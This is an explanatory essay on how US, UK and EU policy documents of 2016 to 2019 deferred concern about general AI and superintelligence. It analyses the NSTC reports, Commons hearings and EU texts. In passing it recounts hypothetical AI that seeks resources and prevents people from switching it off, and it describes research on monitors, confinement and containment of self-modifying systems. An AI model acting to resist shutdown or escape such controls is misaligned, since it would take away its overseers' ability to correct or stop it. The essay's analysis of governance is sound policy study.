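# How US, UK and EU policy documents of 2016 to 2019 set aside superintelligence as a speculative concern

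## What did policymakers mean by general AI and superintelligence, and which documents discussed them?

Between 2016 and 2019 the US government, the UK Parliament and government, and the institutions of the European Union published their first broad policy documents on artificial intelligence (AI). These documents mostly covered jobs, privacy, bias, legal liability and research funding. Most also mentioned that machines might one day match or far outdo people at every kind of mental work, but gave reasons for not making policy about it. Officials borrowed the terms for this possibility from computer scientists and philosophers, and did not always mean quite the same thing by them.

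### The terms

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) distinguished narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as translation, image recognition or playing a strategy game, and was already used for trip planning, shopping recommendations and targeted advertising. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), was a "notional" future system whose behaviour would look intelligent and be "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". According to a footnote, narrow AI was not a single technique, and nobody had managed to generalise a narrow solution because each problem seemed to need its own methods.

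This definition concerns behaviour, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or understanding anything. It also requires breadth, so a system that beat specialists at most mental tasks but failed at a few that ordinary people manage would not meet it on a strict reading. The NSTC proposed no test for borderline cases.

In the UK, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee described general AI as "akin to human intelligence" in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). It raised the term while discussing translation software, which in the MPs' view does not understand what it translates. On this view, general AI involves understanding, which good output alone would not prove. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence allowed for either understanding or convincing simulation in *AI in the UK* (2018). It described general AI as able to think, "or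 at least simulate convincingly", every intellectual capacity of a human being, and said it might surpass them. The peers used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless they said otherwise.

Superintelligence, a more distant prospect than general AI, is a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive, but it is not superintelligent because it has no advantage in other fields. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) described superintelligence as general AI "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and able to bring about revolutionary economic and technological change much faster than people are used to.

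An intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, is one conjectured route from general AI to superintelligence. In the NSTC's account, people have a sufficiently intelligent AI develop a better one, which develops a better one still, and so on until machines far exceed human intelligence. The speed of this process depends on whether successive steps get easier or harder. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten redesigns fit within four years. If the problems get harder as fast as the designers get smarter, so that every redesign takes two years, ten redesigns take twenty years. The NSTC thought it "far from certain" that explosive growth was likely or even possible. It considered a gradual rise that continued past human level another plausible course, so it doubted the speed of the rise more than where it might end.

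The prospect of losing control made general AI and superintelligence a matter for governments. People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct, restrain or stop it. The NSTC described a dystopian vision in which superintelligent machines in charge of many critical systems could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Loss of control differs from autonomy, which the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) defined as a robot's ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control or influence. A driverless car can be autonomous in that sense and still be under its owner's control, as long as the owner can switch it off.

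### What AI could do in 2016

The technical evidence available to officials was mixed. On ImageNet, a contest in which programs identify what a photograph shows, the best error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, against about 5 per cent for people. The NSTC noted that the pace surprised AI experts. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at the board game Go. Go offers more possible moves at each turn than chess, and many researchers had regarded it as an unsolved "grand challenge". Much of this progress came from deep learning, which adjusts a very large number of parameters in layers of simple connected units until their output fits the examples.

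These systems were also brittle and limited to narrow tasks. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee pointed out that AlphaGo could only play Go. Translation programs struggled with syntax. Image classifiers could confidently label pictures that anyone would see as random noise, and their makers could seldom explain simply why a trained model worked. The NSTC saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and two years later the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence still found "little to no progress" towards general AI. Chatbots that use a single model to converse, translate and write software came later.

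### Why officials had to address the subject

The field of artificial intelligence began with the ambition of building machines with general intelligence. Alan Turing closed his 1950 paper on machine intelligence with the hope that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". Four scientists gave the field its name in their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where they wanted to find out how machines might use language, form concepts and "improve themselves". In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He argued that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that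 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom and colleagues still cite Good's paper for the idea.

For decades the argument had a small audience. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wider one in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. He concluded that researchers had to solve the problem of control before anyone built such a machine. That same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted this line in the introduction to its report. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called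 AI probably the biggest existential threat facing humanity. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did many leading AI researchers. The research priorities attached to the letter covered employment, law and the verification of software, as well as the long-term control of advanced systems.

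Concern about losing control of AI also came from within AI research. Stuart Russell, one of Hawking's co-authors on that letter, had co-written the textbook from which the NSTC took its classification of AI systems. The NSTC nonetheless traced the loss-of-control scenario to science fiction stories and to pronouncements from "some influential industry leaders", whom it did not name. Four organisations that studied catastrophic risk also sent written evidence to the Commons inquiry, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). They were Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute.

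### The documents and who stood behind them

Of the texts from these years, the American report came closest to a government's own view. The NSTC is the main body through which the executive branch coordinates science and technology policy. Its subcommittee on AI, whose members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense and the CIA, developed the report. Its Committee on Technology reviewed the text and concurred. President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, signed the covering letter. But the report's recommendations created no legal duties, and it appeared three months before a new president took office.

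In the UK Parliament, a select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that takes evidence and publishes recommendations. Ministers reply in a separate document and may reject the recommendations. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, so the MPs were in part holding ministers to account. The government replied in January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee of 13 peers, including a bishop, heard 57 witnesses. It ceased to exist when it published its report, and the government replied about ten weeks later in the UK government's *AI in the UK* (2018).

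Civil servants at the UK Government Office for Science had meanwhile published an introduction to AI, *Artificial intelligence*, whose foreword compared the technology's potential to that of steam power. According to the UK government's publication notice, *Artificial intelligence* (2016), the introduction addresses what AI is and how people use it, what benefits it may bring, and how to manage the ethical and legal risks.

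The European Parliament has even less power to turn its resolutions into law. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose legislation. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons, as the news site EUbusiness explained at the time. The robotics resolution, which was not binding, passed by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary *Civil law rules on robotics*. It grew out of the European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs' *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a draft by the rapporteur Mady Delvaux. In both versions, the lines about AI surpassing human intellect are in the recitals, the "whereas" clauses that give a resolution's background. The requests to the Commission come in the numbered paragraphs after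 them.

The last of the EU documents, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), came from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG). Its list of concerns included self-improving general AI, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) noted in its summary. The HLEG was an independent group of 52 experts whom the Commission had appointed that summer, according to DataEthics' *European High Level AI Expert Group Publishes First Draft of Ethics Guidelines*; one of the site's co-founders was a member. The draft included a notice that it did not commit any member to a position on specific points. The legal news service Mondaq described the guidelines as not legally binding and not intended to replace regulation. The group received more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy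 AI* (2018). It later presented a final version based on three principles, listed in Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI* as lawful, ethical and robust AI.

These differences limit what readers can infer from a given sentence. A committee of peers set superintelligence aside, but that did not make this the position of any minister. Nor did the Commission take a side when a panel of academics and company staff failed to agree about it. Likewise, a warning in a rapporteur's draft shows what one member was prepared to put to her colleagues.

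| Date | Document | Issuing body | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2016 | Draft report on civil law rules on robotics | European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs | Rapporteur's draft, no legal force |
| 12 October 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | National Science and Technology Council | Government report with recommendations |
| 12 October 2016 | *Robotics and artificial intelligence* | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Parliamentary committee report |
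| 9 November 2016 | *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making* | Government Office for Science | Government introductory paper |
| 16 January 2017 | Response to the Commons committee | UK government | Statement of government policy |
| 16 February 2017 | Resolution on civil law rules on robotics | European Parliament | Non-binding resolution |
| 16 April 2018 | *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* | House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Parliamentary committee report |
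| 28 June 2018 | Response to the Lords committee | UK government | Statement of government policy |
| 18 December 2018 | Draft ethics guidelines | European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence | Outside expert advice, working draft |
| April 2019 | Final ethics guidelines | The same expert group | Outside expert advice, non-binding |

### Three arguments for deferral

Naming a long-term risk in an official document while declining to base present policy on it is a form of deferral. The remoteness argument for deferral is that general AI is too far off to matter for present policy. The disagreement argument is that policy should wait because experts do not agree that the risk is real. The coverage argument is that policies for present-day AI risks are also the right preparation for long-term ones. Policymakers may use more than one of these arguments in a single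 document.

Two arguments for concentrating on present problems were already in circulation while the White House was gathering views for its report. At the first of its public workshops in 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that there was ample time to deal with AGI later and that current effort should go to issues like jobs and privacy. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, an account for the Future of Life Institute, also quoted Kay Firth-Butterfield, who led an ethics panel at the AI company Lucid. She thought that solving a present problem, the opacity of machine-learning decisions that affect citizens' rights, would help make future systems clearer. Etzioni's argument would no longer hold if AGI were expected soon. Firth-Butterfield's depends less on when general AI arrives than on whether the techniques that make a welfare decision traceable would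 still work on a machine more capable than the people inspecting it.

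## Why did the US government say superintelligence should have little effect on policy?

In October 2016 the US National Science and Technology Council's report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* gave two reasons why superintelligence should have little effect on policy. It said that general AI was decades away, and that the right policies for the coming years would be almost the same whether or not fears about superintelligence were well founded. The first reason resembles Etzioni's argument at the White House workshop, and the second resembles Firth-Butterfield's. The passage is about a page long and makes several other claims. Some of these are predictions about technology and others are judgements about what a government should do. The report's conclusion does not depend on all of them.

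### Who wrote the passage

The report came from the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which the NSTC set up in May 2016. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The passage on superintelligence names no individual and attributes its conclusion to the Committee on Technology, the more senior body that reviewed the text. The conclusion was therefore an official position and cannot be taken as Felten's personal opinion.

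The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gathered views over about two months in 2016. Between 24 May and 7 July, it held five public workshops with universities and other partners, in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, DC. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The Pittsburgh workshop, which Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted, was about safety and control. OSTP also asked for written comments and received 161 responses.

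According to the NSTC, commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable for the time being, and that agencies could adapt their existing rules. The NSTC similarly recommended that if a risk fell under existing rules, as with driverless cars or drones, officials should start by asking whether those rules already dealt with it. This approach works better for driverless cars than for superintelligence, because no agency had rules on superintelligence to adapt.

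### The forecasts

The passage opens with the "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) added that many decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made "little headway". Treating this record as a forecast requires assuming that later research would meet the same obstacle, and officials had not settled that point. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (NSTC, 2016), a companion document on federal research published that same month, states that researchers were still exploring how narrow and general AI relate, and that lessons from one might improve the other.

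The NSTC also wrote that private-sector experts had reached a consensus that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and that the Committee on Technology concurred. In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, that is, before October 2036. But a footnote to the sentence about consensus gives a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away, so some experts expected general AI within the period in which the letter called it very unlikely. The footnote cites no survey for the consensus, though the NSTC mentioned one elsewhere in the report.

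The research plan words the same claim more carefully. In it, the NSTC wrote that there was "no general consensus", although most AI researchers believed general AI was "still decades away". Both sentences give the same majority view but differ on the minority, which matters more for a risk than for most forecasts. A government planning for floods, for example, wants to know how likely a bad year is as well as what happens in a typical one. "Very unlikely" leaves some probability of early arrival, which the covering letter did not quantify.

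The NSTC based its caution about early dates on past predictions. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. Early predictions about machine translation were also far too hopeful. These are good reasons to distrust an early date. However, Simon was wrong only about the timing, and experts had recently underestimated how fast image recognition would improve.

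The NSTC listed further examples in the research plan. Machines first beat the best people at chess in 1997 and at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Atari games, image recognition, speech recognition and Go followed within five years, and the NSTC thought the pace of such milestones appeared to be increasing. Each milestone was a single task, though, and the footnote in the main report warned against inferring a much broader range of abilities from success at one task.

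The NSTC's doubts about an intelligence explosion support its conclusion about policy less than they might seem to, because they mainly concerned speed. If AI rose past human level gradually, governments would have more time between the first general AI and a system that nobody could restrain. That would be a good reason to wait if officials could count on a gradual rise, but the NSTC called it only "another plausible extrapolation".

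The NSTC contrasted the loss-of-control scenario with "a more positive view", which it attributed to many researchers. In this view, AI systems become helpers, assistants, trainers and teammates, and their designers make them safe and ethical. The NSTC gave no argument that this outcome was more likely. It also assumed that designers would know how to make a very capable system safe, which Bostrom and others doubted. Even for the systems of 2016, the NSTC called the lack of methods for ensuring safe and predictable performance "a critical gap in current AI technology".

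### The policy claims

The US government concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the policies it should adopt in the near to medium term if the fears are justified are "almost exactly the same policies" as those it should adopt if they are not. If so, officials can choose policies for that period without deciding whether superintelligence is a real danger.

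The claim has two limits, "almost" and "near-to-medium term". The NSTC did not list the few policies that would differ or say when the medium term ends. For the policies that would differ, the probability that the fears are right does matter. A measure is worth its cost if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by that probability, is greater than the cost. With made-up figures, a $10 million programme that would prevent a $1 trillion loss would be worth its cost if the probability were above one in 100,000. An event that officials consider very unlikely can easily be more probable than that.

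But this calculation assumes that the programme would work. If it had only one chance in a thousand of preventing the loss, *p* would have to be above one in 100. This is a serious defence of the NSTC's position. In 2016 nobody knew what a general AI system would look like, so nobody could be confident that a rule written for it would help. The defence is weaker when applied to research, since one purpose of research is to find out which measures would work.

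The NSTC seems to have accepted this difference. It advised the government to attack "the less extreme risks already seen today", such as those to security, privacy and safety, as the best way to build capacity for addressing the longer-term ones. By capacity it presumably meant people, knowledge and methods, since a privacy rule would not itself restrain a superintelligent machine. But in the same sentence it also recommended "investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". This recommendation is one of the differences that the word "almost" allows for, because a government that was sure the fears were groundless would have little reason to study how to manage the challenges of superintelligence.

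Some of the people most worried about superintelligence welcomed the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the control of advanced AI, had sent a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, MIRI called the result "very promising" and singled out the recommendation on long-term research. MIRI had been campaigning for such research, so the recommendation gave the worried side something it wanted, although it committed no money.

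The NSTC also wrote that, as the field matured, AI practitioners in government and business should consider long-term societal and ethical questions as well as technical ones. In the executive summary, it went further and wrote that practitioners must ensure that AI systems are "governable" and operate consistently with human values. This requirement reflects the same worries about control that the NSTC called speculative in its passage on superintelligence, but it applies to every AI system and makes developers responsible.

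The passage ends by conceding that prudence "dictates some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, though such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". This is weaker than the verdict a few sentences earlier, because a concern can shape a good deal of policy without being its main driver. An official could have quoted the last sentence to support doing more about long-term risk, or the earlier verdict to support doing nothing.

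### Which claims the verdict needs

| Claim in the passage | Kind of claim | What it does for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A broad chasm seems to separate narrow from general AI | Description of the technology in 2016 | Supports the forecast of decades |
| General AI is at least decades away | Forecast | Matters only where the best policies differ |
| An intelligence explosion is far from certain | Forecast | Suggests there may be more time to react |
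| Near-term policies should be almost the same either way | Policy judgement | Enough by itself, apart from the "almost" |
| Attacking present risks best builds capacity for later ones | Policy judgement, with a prediction inside it | Explains why the policies would be the same |
| Government should fund research on longer-term challenges | Recommendation | Makes an exception to "little impact" |
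| Prudence calls for some attention to superintelligence | Policy judgement | Limits how far the verdict goes |

The NSTC claimed that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not fears about superintelligence are justified. If that is true, forecasts are almost unnecessary, because officials should do nearly the same things in the near term whether general AI is five years away or fifty. This argument is stronger than the argument that general AI is remote, because new evidence about timing would not refute it. But it depends heavily on a claim for which the NSTC offered very little support. The NSTC asserted that the two sets of policies match without comparing any actual policies, then moved on to advice about present risks.

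If the same-policies claim is false, the NSTC's conclusion has to rest on the remoteness of general AI. That argument works only if preparing for general AI takes less time than general AI takes to arrive, a premise missing from the passage. If general AI is 30 years away, a government can wait 20 years if preparation takes 10, but it has to start at once if preparation takes 30. The earliest date in the NSTC's footnote is 2030, and if general AI arrived then, any preparation that took more than 14 years was already late in 2016. The NSTC gave no estimate of how long it would take to learn to control a general AI system.

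### The research plan published alongside it

The companion plan came from a different group, a task force co-chaired by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. The plan set objectives for federal AI research but no policy on the use of AI. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

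In a short section of the plan headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", the NSTC wrote that AI systems "may eventually become capable of 'recursive self-improvement'", which it defined as software making substantial modifications to itself without human programmers. This is a more modest idea than the intelligence explosion in the main report, because a program could rewrite large parts of itself without becoming more intelligent. The plan does not predict that machines will quickly overtake people in intelligence. But people could lose control of either kind of system in a similar way, since the software running after the changes would not be the software they had tested.

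The NSTC called for four lines of research to make self-modifying systems safe. The first is building in a monitor that checks whether a system's behaviour still matches what its designers originally wanted. The second is confinement, which keeps a system from being released while people are still evaluating it. The third is value learning, in which a system works out its users' values, goals or intentions, so that nobody has to write them all down correctly in advance. The fourth and most ambitious is a framework of values with a mathematical proof that the system cannot undo it by modifying itself.

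The plan treats a related problem, "goal misspecification", as a difficulty of present-day systems. Because human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, the goals a programmer writes down may not be the ones they intended. A footnote cites a survey of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from AGI and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from the AI industry and universities. Elsewhere the NSTC quoted the research priorities that accompanied the open letter of January 2015. Ideas from people who worried about superintelligence had therefore reached a federal research plan in the same month that the main report called the long-term risks speculative.

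This does not contradict the main report, which had recommended long-term research. But the plan also contains a section on "pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence", which says that general AI was decades away and would require "a long-term, sustained research effort". The NSTC was using the distance of general AI as a reason to begin work on building it, which is harder to reconcile with the main report's argument that the dangers of general AI should have little effect on policy because it was so distant.

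In the plan, the NSTC noted that the foundations of both the World Wide Web and deep learning dated from the 1960s, and that more than 30 years of research passed before they became the technologies people knew. If research on controlling general AI were as slow, a government that expected general AI in 30 years would have had no time to spare. Judging by the four lines of research, the task force thought that some of the safety work could begin. This weakens the possible objection that safety researchers would be guessing about a machine that does not exist, whereas engineers can study how to build general AI by improving existing programs.

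The NSTC also admitted in the plan that nobody had a good understanding of the theoretical capabilities and limits of AI, or a unified theory of why machine learning often worked so well in practice. This is a reason to be uncertain about any predicted date for superintelligence, including a distant one.

### The JASON study of January 2017

Three months later the Department of Defense received *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that the panel reviewed the state of AI research and its possible military uses, and distinguished AI from AGI. The panel was enthusiastic about AI in general in the passage the Federation quoted, calling AI technologies "of great importance" to the department's missions and the key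 to gaining an advantage over rival powers of similar strength.

JASON was much harsher than the NSTC about catastrophic risk. The NSTC allowed that the fears might be justified, but argued that policy should be much the same either way. In a passage quoted in a MIRI (2017) newsletter, JASON rejected the fears themselves, saying that "the claimed 'existential threats' posed by AI seem at best uninformed". Anyone who accepts that judgement doesn't need the remoteness, disagreement or coverage arguments, because on that view there is no serious danger to defer.

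"Uninformed" is a strange word for a group that included an AI researcher as prominent as Stuart Russell, though it better fits some of the celebrity commentary of the time. MIRI printed the JASON line next to one from the World Economic Forum's 2017 *Global Risks Report*, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The Forum thought it might be "prudent – or even morally obligatory" to consider feasible scenarios and how to avoid serious threats, since an AGI might improve itself into a superintelligence.

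The JASON study advised one department and did not set policy. But it was more useful than the NSTC's passage to officials who wanted a scientific reason to ignore superintelligence, because the passage required some attention to the subject and some research.

### What changed by 2019

The Trump administration kept most of the 2016 research plan when it issued an update in June 2019 under the same title, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2019). In September 2018 the government had asked the public which parts to revise. It received nearly 50 responses, none of which called for removing any of the seven research strategies. NITRD (2019), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, reported that the feedback had affirmed that every part of the 2016 plan was still relevant.

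The update therefore reprints the 2016 text of the seven strategies with only minor edits and adds new material in shaded boxes. The paragraph on recursive self-improvement and the four lines of safety research is unchanged. The update also keeps the section on general AI, including the statement that most researchers thought it "still decades away".

The reprinted text is weak evidence of what officials believed in 2019. The NSTC warned that some of the old details might be out of date, and nothing suggests that anyone asked researchers again before reprinting the sentence about decades. But the new administration kept the paragraph despite having different priorities, which shows that it had no objection to federal research on self-modifying AI, or at least did not think the paragraph worth removing.

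The update left out the 2016 section on the current state of AI. In that section, the NSTC had noted that there had been little progress on general AI, and suggested that the field might be at the start of a "third wave" of more general systems. The NSTC was probably just tidying the document, since it still wrote in a new box that much of the current progress was in specialised, well-defined tasks.

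In a new box on long-term research, the NSTC described general-purpose AI as a long-term goal and called for sustained efforts "to fully realize the vision" of it. In another new box, on safety, it expressed more concern than in the 2016 text. It said researchers had learned a good deal about how AI systems could do, learn or reveal the wrong thing, but technical solutions "remain elusive". The NSTC asked for methods to secure the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI", and wanted these methods to scale with the systems' capability. Containment resembles the confinement research of 2016, but it now appeared among the general requirements for trustworthy AI, without any reference to self-improving machines.

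The programmes that the update lists under safety dealt with nearer-term problems. The Department of Transportation had published guidance on automated vehicles. IARPA had announced two programmes on the security of AI systems, and the defence research agency DARPA had announced one on making them robust against deception. The Defense Department had also committed to leading in military ethics and AI safety. The list covers only a selection of recent work, so someone may still have been funding research on self-modifying systems. But it fits the first half of the NSTC's 2016 advice, to attack present risks, much better than the second half.

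The main AI initiative of those years, Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, had other aims. President Trump signed it on 11 February 2019. According to the NSTC's summary, its key directives told federal agencies to prioritise AI research, improve access to data and computing, maintain US leadership in technical standards, and prepare workers for AI. The update quotes the order's instruction on research budgets in the same box that names general-purpose AI as a long-term goal.

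The update did not revisit the judgment that superintelligence should have little effect on policy. It was designed to cover only research priorities, and the NSTC stated that it recommended no policy or regulation. Some outside advisers later questioned the research goal. When OSTP asked for ideas for another revision, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, sent 15 recommendations. The first in its *Recommendations to OSTP* was to "adopt caution" in long-term research that could produce general-purpose or human-like AI.

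## How did the UK Parliament and government treat general AI?

British MPs heard arguments for and against preparing for general AI in May 2016, while the White House was still holding its workshops. Some witnesses argued, as the NSTC later did, that general AI was remote and that work on current problems would also address its risks. One added that talk of runaway machines distracts people from what AI is doing now. Another witness asked for research on long-term risks, and for rules that would still work if AI became far more capable. The MPs' report, published in October on the same day as the NSTC's, described general AI in a few lines and quoted a warning about it, but made no recommendations about it.

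### What the scientists told MPs

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned six witnesses on 24 May 2016. Its chair, the Conservative MP Nicola Blackwood, began by contrasting Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" with the view that general AI was decades away. She asked Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing a Royal Society working group on machine learning, about the actual state of AI. Jennings said that people already used narrow AI every day on their phones and on Facebook, but that general AI was "an extremely long way away" because building it was an exceedingly difficult scientific and engineering challenge.

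The Labour MP Graham Stringer later asked what he called the "Terminator" question. He wanted to know whether AI could get out of control, even in the "middle distance", like the weapons system in the film that becomes self-aware and turns against people. Jennings answered that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". The leap from existing techniques was too difficult, he said, and "we just do not know how to do it". This was a bolder version of the American argument that general AI was remote. The covering letter to the NSTC report called general AI very unlikely within 20 years, while Jennings's claim covered the lifetime of everyone in the room, which for a 40-year-old could be expected to extend into the 2050s.

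Stringer asked about the more distant future. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, which represented the public research funders, replied that the future was hard to predict. When Stringer pointed out that Nelson was not ruling it out, Nelson said that the pressing issue was to use the technology well and regulate it properly, and that "if we do that, those scenarios are headed off right away". This is a stronger version of the coverage argument than the NSTC's, because Nelson expected good regulation to prevent the later risks altogether.

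A few minutes earlier, Jim Dowd, another Labour MP, had asked the witnesses how anyone could check a system that keeps learning after its release. Jennings said that engineers could prove a good deal about software that stays the same, if they were willing to pay for it, but that checking adaptive software in general was "an area of science that we do not really know how to do". Nelson agreed and called it a fundamental problem. His confidence about runaway AI therefore depended on research that he knew was unfinished, because regulators cannot require a test that nobody has invented.

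### The argument that superintelligence is a distraction

Rob Buckingham, the director of the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre, answered Stringer first. He accepted that life would change a great deal over a very long time, but warned that by dwelling on science fiction people would "miss the really important thing: what is the impact now on jobs and growth". Stephen Muggleton, who represented an international association of AI researchers, agreed that "Terminator" was a very long way off.

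The distraction argument could be right even if superintelligence were both dangerous and fairly close, provided that attention is scarce and nearer matters are more important. The nearer matters Etzioni had raised were jobs and privacy, but Buckingham mostly had an opportunity in mind. He wanted to know what the country should invest in to lead the field, and he wanted the government to adopt a national robotics strategy he had co-written.

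The hearing suggests that superintelligence was not distracting MPs much. Of the 53 questions they put to Buckingham's panel, six or seven were about general AI, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics or machines getting out of control. The rest covered subjects such as driverless cars, medical research, skills shortages, research funding and the small number of women in engineering. Jennings also described focus groups that the polling company Ipsos MORI was running for the Royal Society. Few participants knew much about machine learning, but once someone had explained it to them, jobs were one of the things they "latched on to".

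Newspapers and films are a more plausible source of distraction. Blackwood ended the hearing by saying that the public misunderstood AI and had little trust in it, partly because of films. If she was right, the public needed better information about the long-term risk, which Parliament could not provide by staying silent. Jennings placed general AI in the distant future, but he too had wanted public engagement to "start now", so that people would know the facts when they formed their opinions. He suggested the Warnock inquiry into fertility treatment in the 1980s as a model, and genetically modified crops as a warning, because he thought engagement on them had come too late.

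### The case for preparing early

Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was the only spokesman for the worried side at the hearing. He told the MPs that it was extremely hard to be confident about dates. He said that AI researchers, when surveyed, typically saw an even chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance in the 2020s. He thought that these researchers might be optimists, since they had chosen to work in the field, but that they knew the technology better than outsiders.

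He did not ask for a law on superintelligence. He said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write them. But legislators were about to make rules for the systems of the next few years, and such rules tend to last. He advised them to check whether each rule would still make sense if the systems became much more powerful. For example, a machine might take small decisions alone but have to consult a person in a meaningful way before carrying out a larger plan. On this view, rules for present-day AI can help with later AI if legislators design them to, whereas Nelson expected good regulation to do so anyway.

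Blackwood asked whether it was too early to work on ways of verifying what a learning system would do. Cotton-Barratt said it would be for most technologies, because research gets easier once there is something to study. He made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme, and thought the main obstacle was that too few people were working on the problem.

He also answered the disagreement argument, although nobody at the hearing had made it. He said reasonable people disagreed about whether it would be easy or hard to get machines to act in line with human interests, but added, "I do not think we should just assume that, therefore, it is easy". He recommended that the government support academic research on the question or conduct its own.

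Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, sat beside him. Moyes said that he had no idea how general AI would develop and that it was in many respects "quite a separate issue" from the autonomous weapons that concerned him. Blackwood replied that the principles were the same. But in her closing question she told the two men that both panels had made clear that many of these technologies were at an early stage and nobody knew where they were going. The panels agreed on this but disagreed about whether it was a reason to start work on the long-term problem.

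### What the MPs wrote

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee discussed general AI mainly in a paragraph of its report about translation software. The MPs wrote that general AI did not yet exist and that there was "continuing debate about when such general artificial intelligence might be achieved", and about whether it was possible at all. They followed this with the warning from Hawking and his co-authors against dismissing the idea. They left out the survey dates, Jennings's assurance about the lifetimes of people in the room, and Buckingham's warning about science fiction.

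The disagreement argument starts from a debate like this one, but the MPs did not make the full argument, because they never wrote that policy should wait until experts agreed. The debate they mentioned was about whether and when general AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. After quoting one of the most alarming sentences then in circulation, they moved on to the difference between robots and AI.

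In the chapter on ethics and law, the MPs wrote that "some of the more transformational impacts of AI might still be decades away", while driverless cars and computers that help with cancer diagnosis had already arrived. They did not name the distant impacts. They added that the chapter's ethical and legal issues would come up again as AI spread to more fields, and concluded that those issues deserved attention now. This partly resembles the coverage argument, but the MPs were thinking of new uses for AI and did not claim that the same measures would work on a more intelligent machine.

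A footnote to that conclusion cites an answer in which Cotton-Barratt said of general and powerful AI, "Even if it is still some decades off, it deserves attention". The report uses his remark to support attention to bias, privacy, liability and the chapter's other subjects. It also applies his description of a "small but growing research community looking into these questions" to questions about good governance of robotics and AI in general. At the hearing, he was referring to how very powerful AI might transform society and how to make a good outcome more likely.

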